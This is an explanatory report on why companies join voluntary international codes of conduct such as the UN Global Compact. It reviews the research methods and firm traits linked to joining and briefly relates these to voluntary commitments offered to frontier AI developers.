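# Why firms join voluntary international codes of conduct, and what this suggests for frontier AI developers

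## What a voluntary international code is and how a firm joins one

A voluntary international code of conduct is a written standard for firms in several countries, which they may join or ignore without breaking the law. Such codes cover labour conditions, human rights, pollution, bribery and, since 2023, the development of advanced artificial intelligence. The best known is the UN Global Compact, which the United Nations launched in 2000 and more than 20,000 companies have joined. Researchers in management, political science and sociology have spent about 25 years studying which firms join such codes and why. Their findings are now relevant to the dozen or so companies that train the most capable AI models, because governments have offered those companies several voluntary codes.

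### Codes, laws, company ethics and contracts

Many codes of conduct are not open to outside firms. Staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich-country governments, collected 246 codes for *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), counting any voluntary commitment that sets standards for business conduct. Individual companies had issued 118 of them, industry and trade associations 92, partnerships of NGOs, unions and other stakeholders 32, and inter-governmental organisations 4. The collection was not a random sample, so it doesn't show what share of all codes each group issued.

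Unlike an international code, a company's own code of ethics applies only to that company, which writes it and can rewrite it. Other firms cannot join it. *Codes of Conduct* (Jenkins, 2001), a study for the UN's social research institute, gives Shell's statement of business principles as an example.

A buyer's code for its suppliers is closer to a contract term than to a voluntary code. The OECD quotes a North American retailer that makes compliance by "each and every factory" a condition of doing business and may end the relationship over a violation. A factory owner can legally refuse but would lose the customer. International codes can become similar terms when buyers insist on them. *The Theory and Practice of Learning Networks* (Ruggie, 2002) describes a Hong Kong firm with about 250 field technicians who audited Chinese suppliers of American retail chains against SA8000, an international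 standard for working conditions. SA8000 is legally voluntary for these suppliers but hardly voluntary in practice, and a researcher who counts certificates will count them alongside firms that chose freely.

A state can punish a firm for breaking a law, whereas the usual penalty under a voluntary code is loss of membership. But reporting on social and environmental matters, once wholly voluntary, is becoming compulsory in some countries. According to the UN Global Compact's *Business application handbook*, a member's yearly report to the Compact sometimes also meets a government's requirements.

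### What different codes require

Jenkins sorts codes by who writes them: single companies, trade associations, several stakeholders negotiating together, organisations that publish a model for others to copy, or governments. Sorting codes by what a member has to do is more useful for explaining why firms join, because those requirements determine most of the cost.

| Kind of code | What a member firm does | Example | Who checks |
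|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Declares support for broad norms | The UN Global Compact's ten principles | As a rule, nobody |
| Public reporting | Publishes policies and figures under set headings | Global Reporting Initiative | Readers, and sometimes a hired auditor |
| Certified management system | Sets up written procedures and passes an audit | ISO 14001 (environment), SA8000 (working conditions) | An outside certifier |
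| Sector rules | Follows norms for one industry | Responsible Care (chemicals) | Usually the industry association |
| Pledges negotiated with governments | Signs commitments agreed with one or more governments | Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 | Usually no fixed body |

These kinds of code overlap. The Global Compact combines general principles with a duty to report, and many sector codes include certification. An outside check does not guarantee good conduct. ISO 14001 covers a firm's procedures but does not limit its emissions, and audits can be superficial. Jenkins cites Dara O'Rourke's finding that PricewaterhouseCoopers' inspectors missed labour violations when they walked through factories in Asia, and that one of their tours lasted only 30 minutes.

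### How the Global Compact came about

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Compact in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 31 January 1999 (Annan, 1999, *Secretary-General Proposes Global Compact on Human Rights, Labour, Environment*). He asked business leaders to uphold core values in human rights, labour and the environment without waiting for every country to pass laws. In return, he offered help from UN agencies in incorporating the values into company practice, a dialogue with the companies' critics, and, perhaps more important in his view, political support for open markets. Interest groups were pressing governments at the time to put labour and environmental restrictions into trade agreements, and Annan presented the Compact as another way to reach the same standards. Part of its appeal to business from the start was therefore that it offered an alternative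 to rules that business liked less.

The Compact launched on 26 July 2000. In *A new coalition for universal values*, Annan (2000) explained that day that the founding companies had agreed to advocate the Compact and its nine principles in public, post examples of progress or lessons learned on a UN website at least once a year, and join the UN in partnership projects. The UN added a tenth principle, against corruption, in 2004.

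Critics wanted a binding code with independent monitoring. Ruggie, who had worked on the Compact as Annan's adviser, put the chance that the UN General Assembly would adopt a meaningful code at about zero, and expected that an attempt would unite business against it. He also argued that the UN lacked the staff to monitor companies. Nike alone had more than 750 suppliers in 52 countries, and he roughly calculated that auditing the makers of all consumer goods imported into the United States would take 55,000 technicians, more than the whole UN system employed. He also objected in principle that nobody could yet define terms such as "complicity" in human rights abuses, or the "precautionary" approach to the environment, precisely enough for a rulebook, so firms would have to work out good practice by trial and error and learn from each other's reports.

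Ruggie was defending the Compact, which he had helped to run, but he acknowledged its limits. A firm could publicise one good practice while behaving badly elsewhere, which critics called "bluewash", after the colour of the UN flag. He thought Nestlé's interest in the Compact partly reflected a wish to offset criticism over breast milk substitutes. The Compact also had no direct leverage over what he called "determined laggards".

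### Joining the Compact today

Almost any firm can join the UN Global Compact. It excludes firms under UN sanctions, firms the UN has listed as ineligible vendors for ethical reasons, and firms that earn revenue from landmines, cluster bombs or tobacco manufacturing. The United Nations' *UN Global Compact* page for applicants defines a "company" as having at least 250 full-time employees, but a smaller business can join if it has at least one employee and active operations. Applicants do not have to show that they already meet the Compact's principles.

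The firm fills in an online profile with its ownership, sector, country, revenue and number of employees, and names its highest executive. The application system then generates a letter of commitment to the UN Secretary-General for that executive to sign. By signing, the firm commits to implement the ten principles, support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and report every year. According to Ruggie, sending such a letter typically required board approval in the Compact's early years.

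The ten principles are short. A member should:

1. support and respect internationally proclaimed human rights;
2. avoid complicity in human rights abuses;
3. uphold freedom of association and collective bargaining;
4. help to eliminate forced labour;
5. help to abolish child labour;
6. help to eliminate discrimination at work;
7. take a precautionary approach to environmental problems;
8. promote environmental responsibility;
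9. encourage environmentally friendly technologies;
10. work against corruption.

Members also pay a yearly contribution, which the UN Global Compact's *Our Finances* (2025) sets at $2,500 for firms with revenue of $50 million to $250 million, rising to $30,000 for those with more than $30 billion. Smaller firms pay a fee that varies by country. For the largest companies the fee is less than a millionth of revenue, so it is unlikely to be what keeps them from joining.

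A member's main continuing duty is to submit a yearly report, the Communication on Progress, starting in the calendar year after it joins. The UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* sets a submission window from 1 April to 31 July. The chief executive signs a statement of continued support, and the firm then completes a questionnaire, uploads a sustainability report, or does both. The Compact strongly prefers the questionnaire, which covers governance, human rights, labour, environment and anti-corruption. It does not score or rank the answers, according to its *Communication on Progress Questionnaire* page. The answers appear on the member's public profile, though some recent joiners may report privately.

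A firm that missed the July reporting deadline became "non-communicating" on 1 August 2026. If it has still not reported by 31 December, the UN Global Compact will delist it, or remove it from the list of participants, on 1 January 2027. The Compact may also delist a firm that does not pay, gave false information when it applied, or will not respond to a third party's complaint. As a last resort, it can delist a firm for grave or systematic abuse of the principles, once the firm has admitted the abuse or a court has found it guilty. The Compact has no mandate to monitor whether members comply, so failing to report is much more likely to get a firm delisted than bad conduct is. A delisted firm can return by submitting a new letter from its chief executive, an explanation of what went wrong, and a valid report.

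Membership has grown a great deal. About 400 companies had taken part by early 2002, by Ruggie's count, and the UN Global Compact (2008) reported 4,619 business participants in mid-2008. The current number is uncertain because the Compact's own figures differ. Its chief executive, Ojiambo (2026), wrote of over 20,000 companies in *2026 Annual Letter to UN Global Compact Participants from Sanda Ojiambo*, whereas the year-end review, the UN Global Compact's *2025*, gave more than 23,000. In November the UN Global Compact (2026) reported more than 25,000 "participants", a term that normally includes universities, NGOs and other non-business members. One corporate group can also be counted once or many times, because a parent's commitment covers its whole group but any subsidiary may also join in its own name.

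Many members do not keep up with their reporting. In August 2026 the UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* list had 4,941 names, equal to about a fifth of all participants, though some of these will have reported late. By May 2025 its *Delisted Participants* list had reached 19,165, not far short of the current membership. That total goes back to the early years and includes non-business bodies, firms that withdrew by choice and firms that merged.

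### A code that no firm joins

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are a voluntary standard for firms in many countries and cover much of the same ground as the Global Compact, but they fit the definition badly. They date from the 1970s, well before most of the codes that firms sign, and Jenkins classes them as an inter-governmental code, one that national governments negotiate and agree to. Governments adhere to the Guidelines and recommend them to the multinationals operating in or from their territory. A chief executive has no letter to sign, and the firm pays no membership fee and is on no list from which it could be removed.

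A firm can still face a complaint under the Guidelines even if it has never mentioned them. Each adhering government must maintain a National Contact Point, an office where a union or NGO can bring such a complaint. The office can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it cannot impose fines. A researcher can count the governments that adhere, or the firms that cite the Guidelines in their own policies, but neither number is comparable with the Global Compact's membership, because the first measures decisions by states and the second misses every firm that follows the Guidelines without advertising it. The G7's 2023 code for developers of advanced AI is somewhat similar, since governments agreed the text among themselves and then invited companies to follow it.

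### Three explanations of why firms join

Researchers have proposed many motives for firms that join a code by choice. Orzes, Moretto and colleagues (2018), in *United Nations Global Compact*, reviewed 96 journal articles on the Compact and grouped the motives into pressure, reputation, membership of a network, company performance and ethics. Of these articles, 51 were conceptual and 45 were empirical, so scholars have suggested more motives than they have tested. Most of the work relies on three explanations.

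The first explanation is that firms join under outside pressure from activists, investors, customers, governments or others with influence over them. If that is right, the firms most exposed to this pressure should be the most likely to join.

The second explanation, imitation, is that firms join because comparable firms already have and staying out begins to look odd. If so, the number of earlier joiners in a firm's industry or country should help predict whether it joins.

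On the third account, a code works like a club: its members get a benefit that outsiders cannot, usually a better reputation. A firm should join when that benefit is worth more to it than the cost of meeting the code's requirements.

These motives are hard to separate in practice. When a rival signs, a firm may follow because it feels pressure from customers, because it is copying the rival, or because it wants the same credential, and all three look the same in a list of members. Orzes and colleagues classify competitors' influence as a form of pressure.

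### The AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly qualify. Depending on how close to that level a company's models must be, the group may also include Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others in China.

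Governments began to offer frontier AI developers voluntary codes in 2023, when no G7 country had a comprehensive law on frontier models in force. Legislation moved more slowly than the technology. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only from August 2025. Governments and experts also had little agreement on what a law should require, such as how to test whether a model is dangerous, and the companies held much of the relevant knowledge. Governments that hoped to host the industry also had reason to avoid strict rules that rival countries might not copy.

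Some of this closely resembles Ruggie's case for the Global Compact, especially the point that nobody can write precise rules for practices that are still taking shape. His argument about scale does not apply to AI developers. The UN could not have inspected hundreds of thousands of factories, but a dozen AI developers are few enough for a government to inspect.

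## What counts as uptake and how studies measure it

Researchers use "adoption" to mean at least four things: endorsing a code, reporting on it, implementing it or complying with it. Firms do these things at different rates and probably for different reasons, so two studies of adoption may disagree simply because they measured different acts.

### Four meanings of adoption

| Meaning | What the firm has done | A possible measure for the Global Compact |
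|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Accepted the code in a public statement, signature or letter | The list of participants |
| Reporting | Published an account of its progress | Whether the yearly report is up to date |
| Implementation | Changed its policies and practices to carry out the code | Whether it has a human rights policy |
| Compliance | Behaved as the code asks | Inspections, pollution levels, recorded incidents |

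Bernhagen and Mitchell came close to measuring all four in a 2010 study of the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest listed companies. *The role of institutional pressures in shaping corporate social performance*, a doctoral thesis by de Paula Cidade Miranda (2014), reports that they recorded whether each firm was in the Global Compact in 2006, whether its report was up to date, and whether it had an explicit human rights policy. Their fourth measure was whether the ratings company Innovest had listed the firm among the world's 100 most sustainable corporations. That is a rough guide to compliance, since a firm can behave well and still not make the top 100.

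Endorsement is the easiest of the four to count, and most studies of why firms join rely on it. Uptake in this sense is the share of eligible firms that have joined by a given date. But some codes have no letter to sign, so a study comparing uptake across codes would have to count signed letters for the Global Compact, published reports for the Global Reporting Initiative and certificates for ISO 14001. Researchers also have to decide whether to count firms that have left. The Global Compact has delisted so many participants that the number of firms that ever joined could be nearly twice the current membership.

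Implementation and compliance are harder to tell apart. *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responsiveness* (Thrall 2020) separates responsible behaviours, such as adopting a human rights policy, from outcomes, such as pollution levels or factory conditions. A firm can adopt responsible behaviours without improving outcomes, even when it acts in good faith. Thrall gives the example of Ford, which reported buying materials from more than 4,400 facilities in over 60 countries, with another 10,000 companies supplying it indirectly. Ford's headquarters can adopt a policy quickly, but the policy may take years to affect those suppliers, if it affects them at all.

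Researchers have measured compliance in several ways. Toffel, Short and Ouellet (2014) examined whether supplier factories followed the labour codes that multinational buyers imposed. Boston College's research brief *The effectiveness of United Nations Global Compact (UNGC) participation* uses the number of negative environmental, social or governance incidents after a firm signs. Inspectors can miss violations, and an incident is counted only if somebody notices and publicises it. A firm operating where the press is free may therefore look worse than one operating where it is not.

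Some studies that appear to measure conduct measure reporting. Hamann and colleagues, for example, used companies' own reports to score how well the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange handled human rights. A company that handled human rights well but reported little about it would score badly.

### Which firms go in the denominator

De Paula Cidade Miranda's sample had 4,580 large listed firms, all of them in ASSET4, a Thomson Reuters database that rates companies on environmental, social and governance matters. By the end of 2010, 582 of them (12.7%) had joined the Global Compact. Uptake is far lower as a share of all eligible firms, because the Compact accepts almost any business with an employee. It had about 7,000 business members in 2013, so even if only ten million firms in the world had been eligible, uptake would have been 0.07%.

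Both figures are correct, but the first measures the Compact's uptake among big multinationals and the second measures its spread through the world economy. A narrow denominator can make a practice look close to universal. *The evolution of codes of conduct to ensure labor rights* reports that nearly 80% of European multinationals have adopted codes of conduct, but these are the companies' own codes for their supply chains, and large European firms are among the most likely in the world to have one.

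Many studies that compare countries don't count the firms eligible to join. Berliner and Prakash used the number of Global Compact members in each country, and Perkins and Neumayer divided that number by the country's population. Dividing by population adjusts for a country's size but not for how many firms, or how many large firms, it has.

A third measure of uptake is the share of an industry's output that comes from firms that have joined. Suppose an industry has 100 firms and the five largest make 60% of its products. If only those five join a code, uptake is 5% by number of firms and 60% by output. Large firms join the Global Compact more often than small ones, so its uptake is probably much higher by output than by number. Output is a better measure of how much of an industry a code covers, but a poor one for studying why firms join, because it mostly reflects the decisions of a few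 large firms.

The choice of denominator matters more when the group is small. If six of 12 frontier AI developers joined a code, uptake would be 50%, but it would be 40% if a researcher used a slightly lower threshold for "frontier" and counted 15 developers.

### Has the firm joined? Logistic regression

Most statistical studies of joining use logistic regression, which relates a yes-or-no outcome to several traits at once. The model works with odds rather than probabilities. If a firm has a probability *p* of having joined, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model assumes that

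ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

where each *x* is a trait, such as size or industry, and each *b* is a coefficient that the researcher estimates from the data. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that trait rises by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same.

An odds ratio of 2 means that a firm's odds of joining double, not that its chance of joining doubles. A firm with a 5% chance has odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Doubling them gives about 0.105, which converts back to a chance of about 9.5%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. A firm with a 60% chance has odds of 1.5, which double to 3, and its chance rises 15 points to 75%. For a firm with a 90% chance, the same odds ratio adds fewer than five points.

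The size of an odds ratio also depends on the unit used to measure each trait. In her simplest model, de Paula Cidade Miranda found an odds ratio of 1.72 for firm size, but she measured size as the logarithm of the number of employees, so one unit means about 2.7 times as many staff. For a firm with twice as many staff, the ratio is about 1.46, which would raise the sample's average chance of 12.7% to about 17.5%.

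Her largest odds ratios need the same care. In one model, the odds ratio for the share of firms in the same industry that had joined was about 200. She describes this as making a firm 200 times more likely to join, but a probability of 12.7% cannot rise 200-fold. The share runs from 0 to 1, so the ratio compares an industry where every firm has joined with one where none has. For a more realistic difference of ten percentage points, the odds ratio is about 1.7, similar to her figure for size.

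A model's overall accuracy can also mislead. Her simplest model classified 85.1% of firms correctly, but so few firms had joined that guessing "not a member" for every firm would do about as well. The model identified only 2.4% of the actual members. Adding country and industry traits and ratings of the firm's social performance raised that share to 49.3%, so about half of the members still could not be identified from the traits she had measured.

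### When did it join? Event-history analysis

Logistic regression on a single date treats a firm that joined in the first month and one that joined last week as the same. It also treats a firm that has not joined yet as one that never will. Event-history analysis, also called duration or survival analysis, avoids both problems by following firms over time. In each period the researcher takes the firms that have not yet joined and asks which of them join next. The chance of joining in that period, for a firm still outside, is called the hazard. A common version, the Cox model, is

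*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × *e*^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Here *h*₀(*t*) is a baseline hazard that can rise or fall over time as the code becomes better known, and a firm's traits multiply it up or down. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, among firms that haven't yet joined, those with the trait are joining at twice the rate of those without it. A firm that still hasn't joined when the data end counts as a non-joiner only up to that date.

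Suppose, for example, that 10% of the large firms still outside a code join each year, and 5% of the small ones, so that large non-members always join at twice the rate of small ones. After one year, 10% of large firms and 5% of small firms are members, and the odds ratio is about 2.1. After ten years, the shares are 65% and 40%, and the odds ratio is about 2.8. Two researchers who took snapshots of membership nine years apart would therefore report different effects of size, even though the firms' behaviour had not changed.

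Researchers have used event-history models less often than logistic regression. Nikolaeva and Bicho (2010) used one to study when 600 of the world's top companies took up the Global Reporting Initiative. Lim and Tsutsui (2012) used a Cox model to study 99 countries between 2000 and 2007.

Studies that follow firms over time can also show whether a trait matters more in some years than in others, which data from a single year cannot. *The Global Diffusion of Supply Chain Codes of Conduct* (Altura, Lawrence and Roman, 2021) followed more than 1,800 firms from 2006 to 2015. It found that strong labour institutions in a firm's home country were critical to starting and sustaining the spread of these codes, while investor scrutiny and brand risk became important later.

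De Paula Cidade Miranda used a cruder method to study timing. She split the members into those that joined in 2000–2003, 2004–2007 and 2008–2010, and compared each group only with firms that had never joined. An event-history model would also have counted later joiners as outsiders until they joined, so a firm that joined in 2006 would have been an outsider in 2002. Leaving out these later joiners probably exaggerates the differences between early joiners and outsiders.

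### Why a predictor may not be a cause

A predictor is a trait associated with a higher or lower chance of joining. It may cause firms to join, result from joining, or be correlated with something else that nobody measured.

Reverse causation is easy to overlook when all the data come from around the same date. De Paula Cidade Miranda found that firms with better social, environmental and governance ratings were more likely to be members of the Compact. But the ratings were from 2009, and the members included every firm that had joined by the end of 2010, some of which had belonged for nine years when they were rated. Better firms may have been more likely to join, or members may have improved after joining, or at least learned to write the kind of report that raters reward. The problem is worst in her model of the earliest joiners, which uses ratings from 2009 to predict decisions made from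 2000 to 2003.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using firm traits from before the decision to join, which they call lagging. Some of the problem remains because a firm that plans to join may start to change its policies a year or two ahead.

Omitted traits are harder to handle, because researchers cannot adjust for what they have not measured. De Paula Cidade Miranda's results for size show how much the choice of traits can matter. The coefficient for size was 0.544 in her simplest model and 0.569 after she added traits of the firm's industry and country. When she also added the three performance ratings, it fell to 0.253. For a firm with twice as many employees, that lowers the odds ratio from about 1.48 to 1.19. The regression is consistent with two explanations for this drop. Large firms may join partly because they already have more developed social programmes, in which case the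 size coefficient in the simpler models included the effect of those programmes. Or joining may improve a firm's ratings, in which case adding the ratings removed part of a real effect of size.

Databases don't record some of the reasons firms join. For example, Byrd's 2009 case study of two US public relations companies found that one joined the Global Compact because its senior leadership had a personal relationship with the UN Secretary-General.

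National traits can also be so closely related that a model cannot separate their effects. Across countries, the numbers of universities, local NGOs and global NGOs in the Compact had correlations of about 0.95 or higher, so de Paula Cidade Miranda had to test them one at a time. A study with thousands of firms may cover only a few dozen countries, so it has much less information about national traits than its sample size suggests.

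The samples are narrow. ASSET4 covers large listed companies, mostly from rich countries, whereas the Global Compact also has many small and medium-sized members. A finding that size predicts joining in such a sample therefore comes from comparing large firms with even larger ones. Missing data narrow the sample further. De Paula Cidade Miranda's fullest model had 3,309 firms, and her version for developing countries had only 745. The database also wrongly listed about 40 members as non-members. These were roughly 1% of the firms listed as non-members, but 7% of all the members in the sample. She corrected the errors against the UN's records, but a less careful user of the database would have missed them.

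Finally, some studies include only joiners. Cetindamar and Husoy surveyed Global Compact participants about why they had joined and received 29 replies, which suggested that ethical and economic reasons coexist. Arevalo and colleagues surveyed 213 Spanish participants. Such surveys can collect members' stated reasons for joining, but they cannot show how members differ from non-members. Even if most members say they wanted a better image, most non-members might say the same.

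### How thin the evidence was, and what later work has added

In November 2016, 16 years after the Global Compact began, Orzes and colleagues searched for research on it. They found 248 publications and kept the 96 journal articles that discussed the Compact substantially. Of these, 51 were conceptual papers that argued a position or proposed a theory without testing it on data. The other 45 were empirical and included 28 analyses of existing data, ten case studies, six surveys and one focus group study.

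Even the figure of 45 overstates how much researchers knew about joining, since many of those papers studied what happens afterwards. By the review's own coding, only 12 of the 96 papers tested whether joining was associated with some trait of the firm or its surroundings. Four tested firm size, four tested trade with countries where such codes are common, and only one tested a stock exchange listing. Six papers proposed that firms in countries where lawsuits are frequent avoid signing, and five proposed that a country's good opinion of the UN encourages its firms to join. Both ideas may well be right, but as of 2016 none of the papers proposing them had tested them.

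Most of the studies also had weak designs. In de Paula Cidade Miranda's list of 18 earlier studies of joining the Compact or performance in it, 14 used data from a single point in time.

Dau, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Does global integration stimulate corporate citizenship?*, examined whether two national traits, a country's trade agreements and the quality of its regulation, encourage its firms to join the Compact. *Determinants of UNGC Adoption* (2025), a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, covers 4,453 firms in 69 countries from 2021 to 2024 and lags its predictors to reduce the risk of reverse causation. Large panels like this make chance findings less likely and let researchers see whether a predictor came before joining, but researchers still cannot adjust for traits that nobody recorded. A yearly regression on whether a firm is a member also mixes joining with staying,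 unless the researcher drops each firm once it has joined.

The most useful advance is probably studying outside events that change the value of membership for some firms and not for others. Elliott and Ko's *My Club Runneth Over* examines one such event. In April 2019 the ratings company S&P launched an index of large American companies that do well on environmental, social and governance criteria, and membership of the Global Compact became a key criterion for inclusion. Elliott and Ko compared eligible American firms with firms outside the United States, which were not eligible, before and after the launch, a method called difference-in-differences. As a hypothetical example, if membership rose from 10% to 16% among the eligible firms and from 20% to 23% among the others, the estimated effect would be six points minus three, or three points. They found that eligible American firms became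 more likely to join the Compact and stay in it.

This design removes the effect of constant differences between the two groups, even unmeasured ones such as a lasting American wariness of the UN. It depends on the assumption that membership would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. If American investors became more interested in social responsibility at around the same time for unrelated reasons, researchers would wrongly attribute the result to the index. Even so, the design provides much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between membership and ratings from the same year.

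## Size, visibility, money and boards: traits of the firm

Large companies are usually also well known, well funded and listed on a stock exchange, with large boards of directors. If a researcher finds that large companies join codes more often, any of these traits may be the reason. The traits do not always go together. A firm that makes parts for other manufacturers can have billions in sales and a name that few consumers recognise, while a fashion label with 50 employees can be famous. A huge retailer with thin margins may have few spare resources, meaning money and staff that it does not need for its ordinary business.

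### Large firms join more often

Bennie, Bernhagen and Mitchell (2007), in *The Logic of Transnational Action*, studied the world's 2,000 largest companies and treated joining the Global Compact as a political act, like lobbying. They expected the traits that explain ordinary corporate political activity to explain membership too. They also expected firms to join to build a good reputation on the environment and human rights, and thought the strength of this motive would depend on what the firm does, where else it could invest and how its home public regards the UN. The results supported both ideas. Political factors, firm traits and industry traits all helped predict membership, and larger firms were more likely to have joined.

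Bernhagen and Mitchell (2010), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods*, studied the Forbes Global 2000 and again found that size predicted membership. They also found that firms selling goods or services to the UN were more likely to be members. The two studies share authors and cover much the same companies, so the second is not really independent confirmation of the first. But Orzes and colleagues list two further studies with the same result for size, one of large South African companies and one of Latin American firms. Their review records the direction of each effect but not its magnitude.

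The most useful source on effect sizes is Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell (2013), *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs*. They followed 2,019 listed companies in 41 countries from 2004 to 2008, 109 of which joined the Global Compact. They excluded service firms, including software and internet companies. They also dropped each member from the data after the year it joined, so their results concern joining the Compact rather than staying in it.

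In an average year, about 1.7% of the firms still outside the Compact joined it. A firm whose sales were one standard deviation above its country's average had odds of joining about 1.23 times as high as those of a firm with average sales. Its yearly chance was higher by about a third of a percentage point, or a fifth of the average chance. One standard deviation is a large gap, about $15 billion in yearly sales across the whole sample, where the mean was $6 billion.

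This estimate probably understates the effect of size, because a second variable in the same regression also depends on sales. Kayser and colleagues adjusted for each company's environmental damage, using figures from Trucost, a firm that sells environmental data to investors. Trucost estimates the damage per dollar of revenue in each industry and multiplies it by the company's revenue. A company that doubles its sales without changing its mix of businesses therefore doubles its estimated damage, and that doubling by itself is associated with 21% to 25% higher odds of joining. The apparent tendency of heavy polluters to join more often may therefore partly reflect their size.

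### Do large firms join because people watch them?

Activists and journalists pay more attention to large, recognisable companies, so they may join a code to answer criticism or head it off. Few researchers have tested this directly, because most use size as a stand-in for visibility, which doesn't distinguish well-known companies from those that are merely large. Kayser and colleagues, for example, explicitly measure a company's visibility to outsiders by its annual sales compared with other firms in its country, and they note that many other researchers do the same.

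They argue that joining a code itself draws attention, because outsiders start to ask whether the new member is sincere. A company already under constant scrutiny has little more to lose from this, but an obscure company with something to hide may prefer to stay out.

To test this, they used selective disclosure as a sign that a company had something to hide. For each company, they took the share of relevant environmental indicators it published and subtracted the share of its estimated environmental damage that those indicators covered. A high score means the company appears open while leaving out its worst damage. For example, a company that publishes six of ten indicators, but only those behind 20% of its damage, scores 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4. A rise of one standard deviation in this score was associated with a fall of 0.54 percentage points in the yearly chance of joining, nearly a third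 of the average chance.

The deterrent was weaker for large companies. For a firm with average sales for its country, the coefficient on selective disclosure was about −1.40, and for a firm two standard deviations above the average it was about −0.78. That fits the theory, but it could also be because large companies have lawyers and press officers who can deal with criticism.

Research on the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the public reporting standard, comes closer to measuring fame. Bicho's (2010) master's thesis, *Marketing and Institutional Factors in the Voluntary Adoption of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that 228 of 601 top global companies (38%) had adopted the GRI's framework between 1999 and 2009. She tested three things that might make a company visible: whether it owned one of the world's 100 most valuable brands in the consultancy Interbrand's ranking, how often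 the media mentioned its social responsibility work, and how often it publicised that work itself.

Owning a top brand had no detectable effect on adoption. The odds ratio was about 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.44, so the data rule out a very large positive effect but not a moderate one. Media mentions and publicity both had positive effects. The odds of adoption were about 1.15 times as high with each increase of one standard deviation in media mentions (27 mentions) or publicity (197 company communications).

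Brand owners were 19% of the adopters but only 9% of the yearly observations, so they probably adopted more often than other firms before any adjustment. Bicho's model held constant media coverage, publicity and membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with high sustainability ratings. If a famous brand leads a company to adopt by attracting coverage or pushing it to improve its ratings, the model removed part of the effect it was meant to find. The model also had no variable for size or profit.

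The media result has a more serious problem. Bicho counted articles and press releases from the same year as the adoption decision, and one of her search terms was "global reporting initiative". A company that adopts the framework and announces it will therefore produce some of the mentions that are supposed to explain its adoption. Nikolaeva and Bicho (2011), in *The Role of Institutional and Reputational Factors in the Voluntary Adoption*, reached the same conclusion about coverage and publicity with a duration model. But Nikolaeva had supervised the thesis, and the article again covers 600 top global companies, so it improves the method without adding a new sample.

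A count of articles about a company's responsibility work doesn't measure how well known the company is. It may mostly identify firms that already do such work and publicize it.

### Can large firms simply afford it?

The Global Compact's fee is trivial for a large company, so any argument about the burden of joining has to be about staff and information. Orzes and colleagues suggest that larger companies have more resources, such as money and information, for carrying out the Compact's principles, and add that this holds mainly in industrialised countries.

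Large firms may join more often partly because they already do much of what a code asks. The best support for this comes from companies' experience with reporting. Kayser and colleagues measured the share of relevant environmental indicators for which a company had already published worldwide figures, which averaged only 5%. A company whose share was ten percentage points higher had about a 2.0% chance of joining each year, instead of 1.7%. Such a company already has the people and software to collect the data, so the yearly report costs it less. The drop in de Paula Cidade Miranda's coefficient for size once she added performance ratings suggests the same explanation.

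This advantage comes from having a good reporting system, which even a small company can have and not every large one does, so it is not quite the same as being rich. The evidence also doesn't show that lack of money keeps firms out of the Compact. Cetindamar and Husoy observed that most of its members from industrial countries were multinationals, whereas those from developing countries were mainly small and medium-sized enterprises. If joining took a lot of spare money, we would expect few of those smaller firms to be members.

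Profitability is a more direct test of whether money matters, and the results conflict. According to Kayser and colleagues, the 2007 study by Bennie and colleagues found that more profitable companies were more likely to join. *Determinants of UNGC Adoption*, the Radboud student thesis, found a positive association between membership and return on assets (profit divided by the value of what a firm owns), but reports that the strength of its results varied by country.

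However, Orzes and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Rodriguez-Fernandez that did not find a correlation between adherence to the Compact and financial performance. They also cite Barros Kimbro and Cao (2011), who argued that some companies join in the hope of raising their share price, especially when it is falling. Both motives could be at work, with profitable firms joining because they have money to spare and struggling firms joining to lift their share price. In a sample with many firms of both kinds, the average effect of profit on joining could be close to zero.

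The direction of cause is also unclear. Arevalo and Aravind (2015), another study in the review, found that membership was associated with revenue growth and cost savings, and treated these as benefits of joining. The Radboud thesis reduces this problem by using financial figures from an earlier period. Overall, profit is a much less reliable predictor than size.

### Did organisers recruit them?

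The people who run a code decide which firms to ask to join, and in the early years they asked large companies. Both explanations so far leave this out, because they assume that a firm decides on its own whether to join.

In *The Road to the Global Compact*, a critical account for the Global Policy Forum, Paine (2000) wrote that the Secretary-General had invited corporations to become partners and that some fifty giant firms had signed. Laetus in Praesens' *Globalization* (2001), also a critical essay, cites Ruggie as giving a target of 1,000 major companies within three years. Bicho, drawing on earlier research, reports that the GRI's founders similarly set out to secure large brand-name companies, partly because such companies already understood or practised reporting, and expected others to copy them. By the end of 2009 about 1,100 firms had adopted the GRI's framework, and a fifth of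 them were on her list of 601 top companies.

The UN could also ask its own suppliers to join. *The Global Compact*, a page on the UN's procurement site in 2007, "strongly encourages all vendors" to take part. Orzes and colleagues quote Bennie and colleagues making the same point to explain why vendors join.

The vendor result is the strongest statistical evidence for recruitment, because the other two explanations give no particular reason to expect it. Selling office furniture or vaccines to the UN does not make a firm famous or rich. But a supplier may instead join to please an important customer, whether or not anybody invited it. The UN tells vendors in its *Procurement Manual*, an online course, that taking part in the Compact has no relation to their registration as suppliers, but a sales manager might still see no harm in joining.

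Recruitment by the founders cannot fully explain the link between company size and joining. Kayser and colleagues excluded firms that had joined before 2004, and sales still predicted joining among the rest. Local offices and UN staff may have kept approaching large companies after that date, but the researchers in these studies did not record which firms were invited, so we cannot tell how much of the link is due to recruitment.

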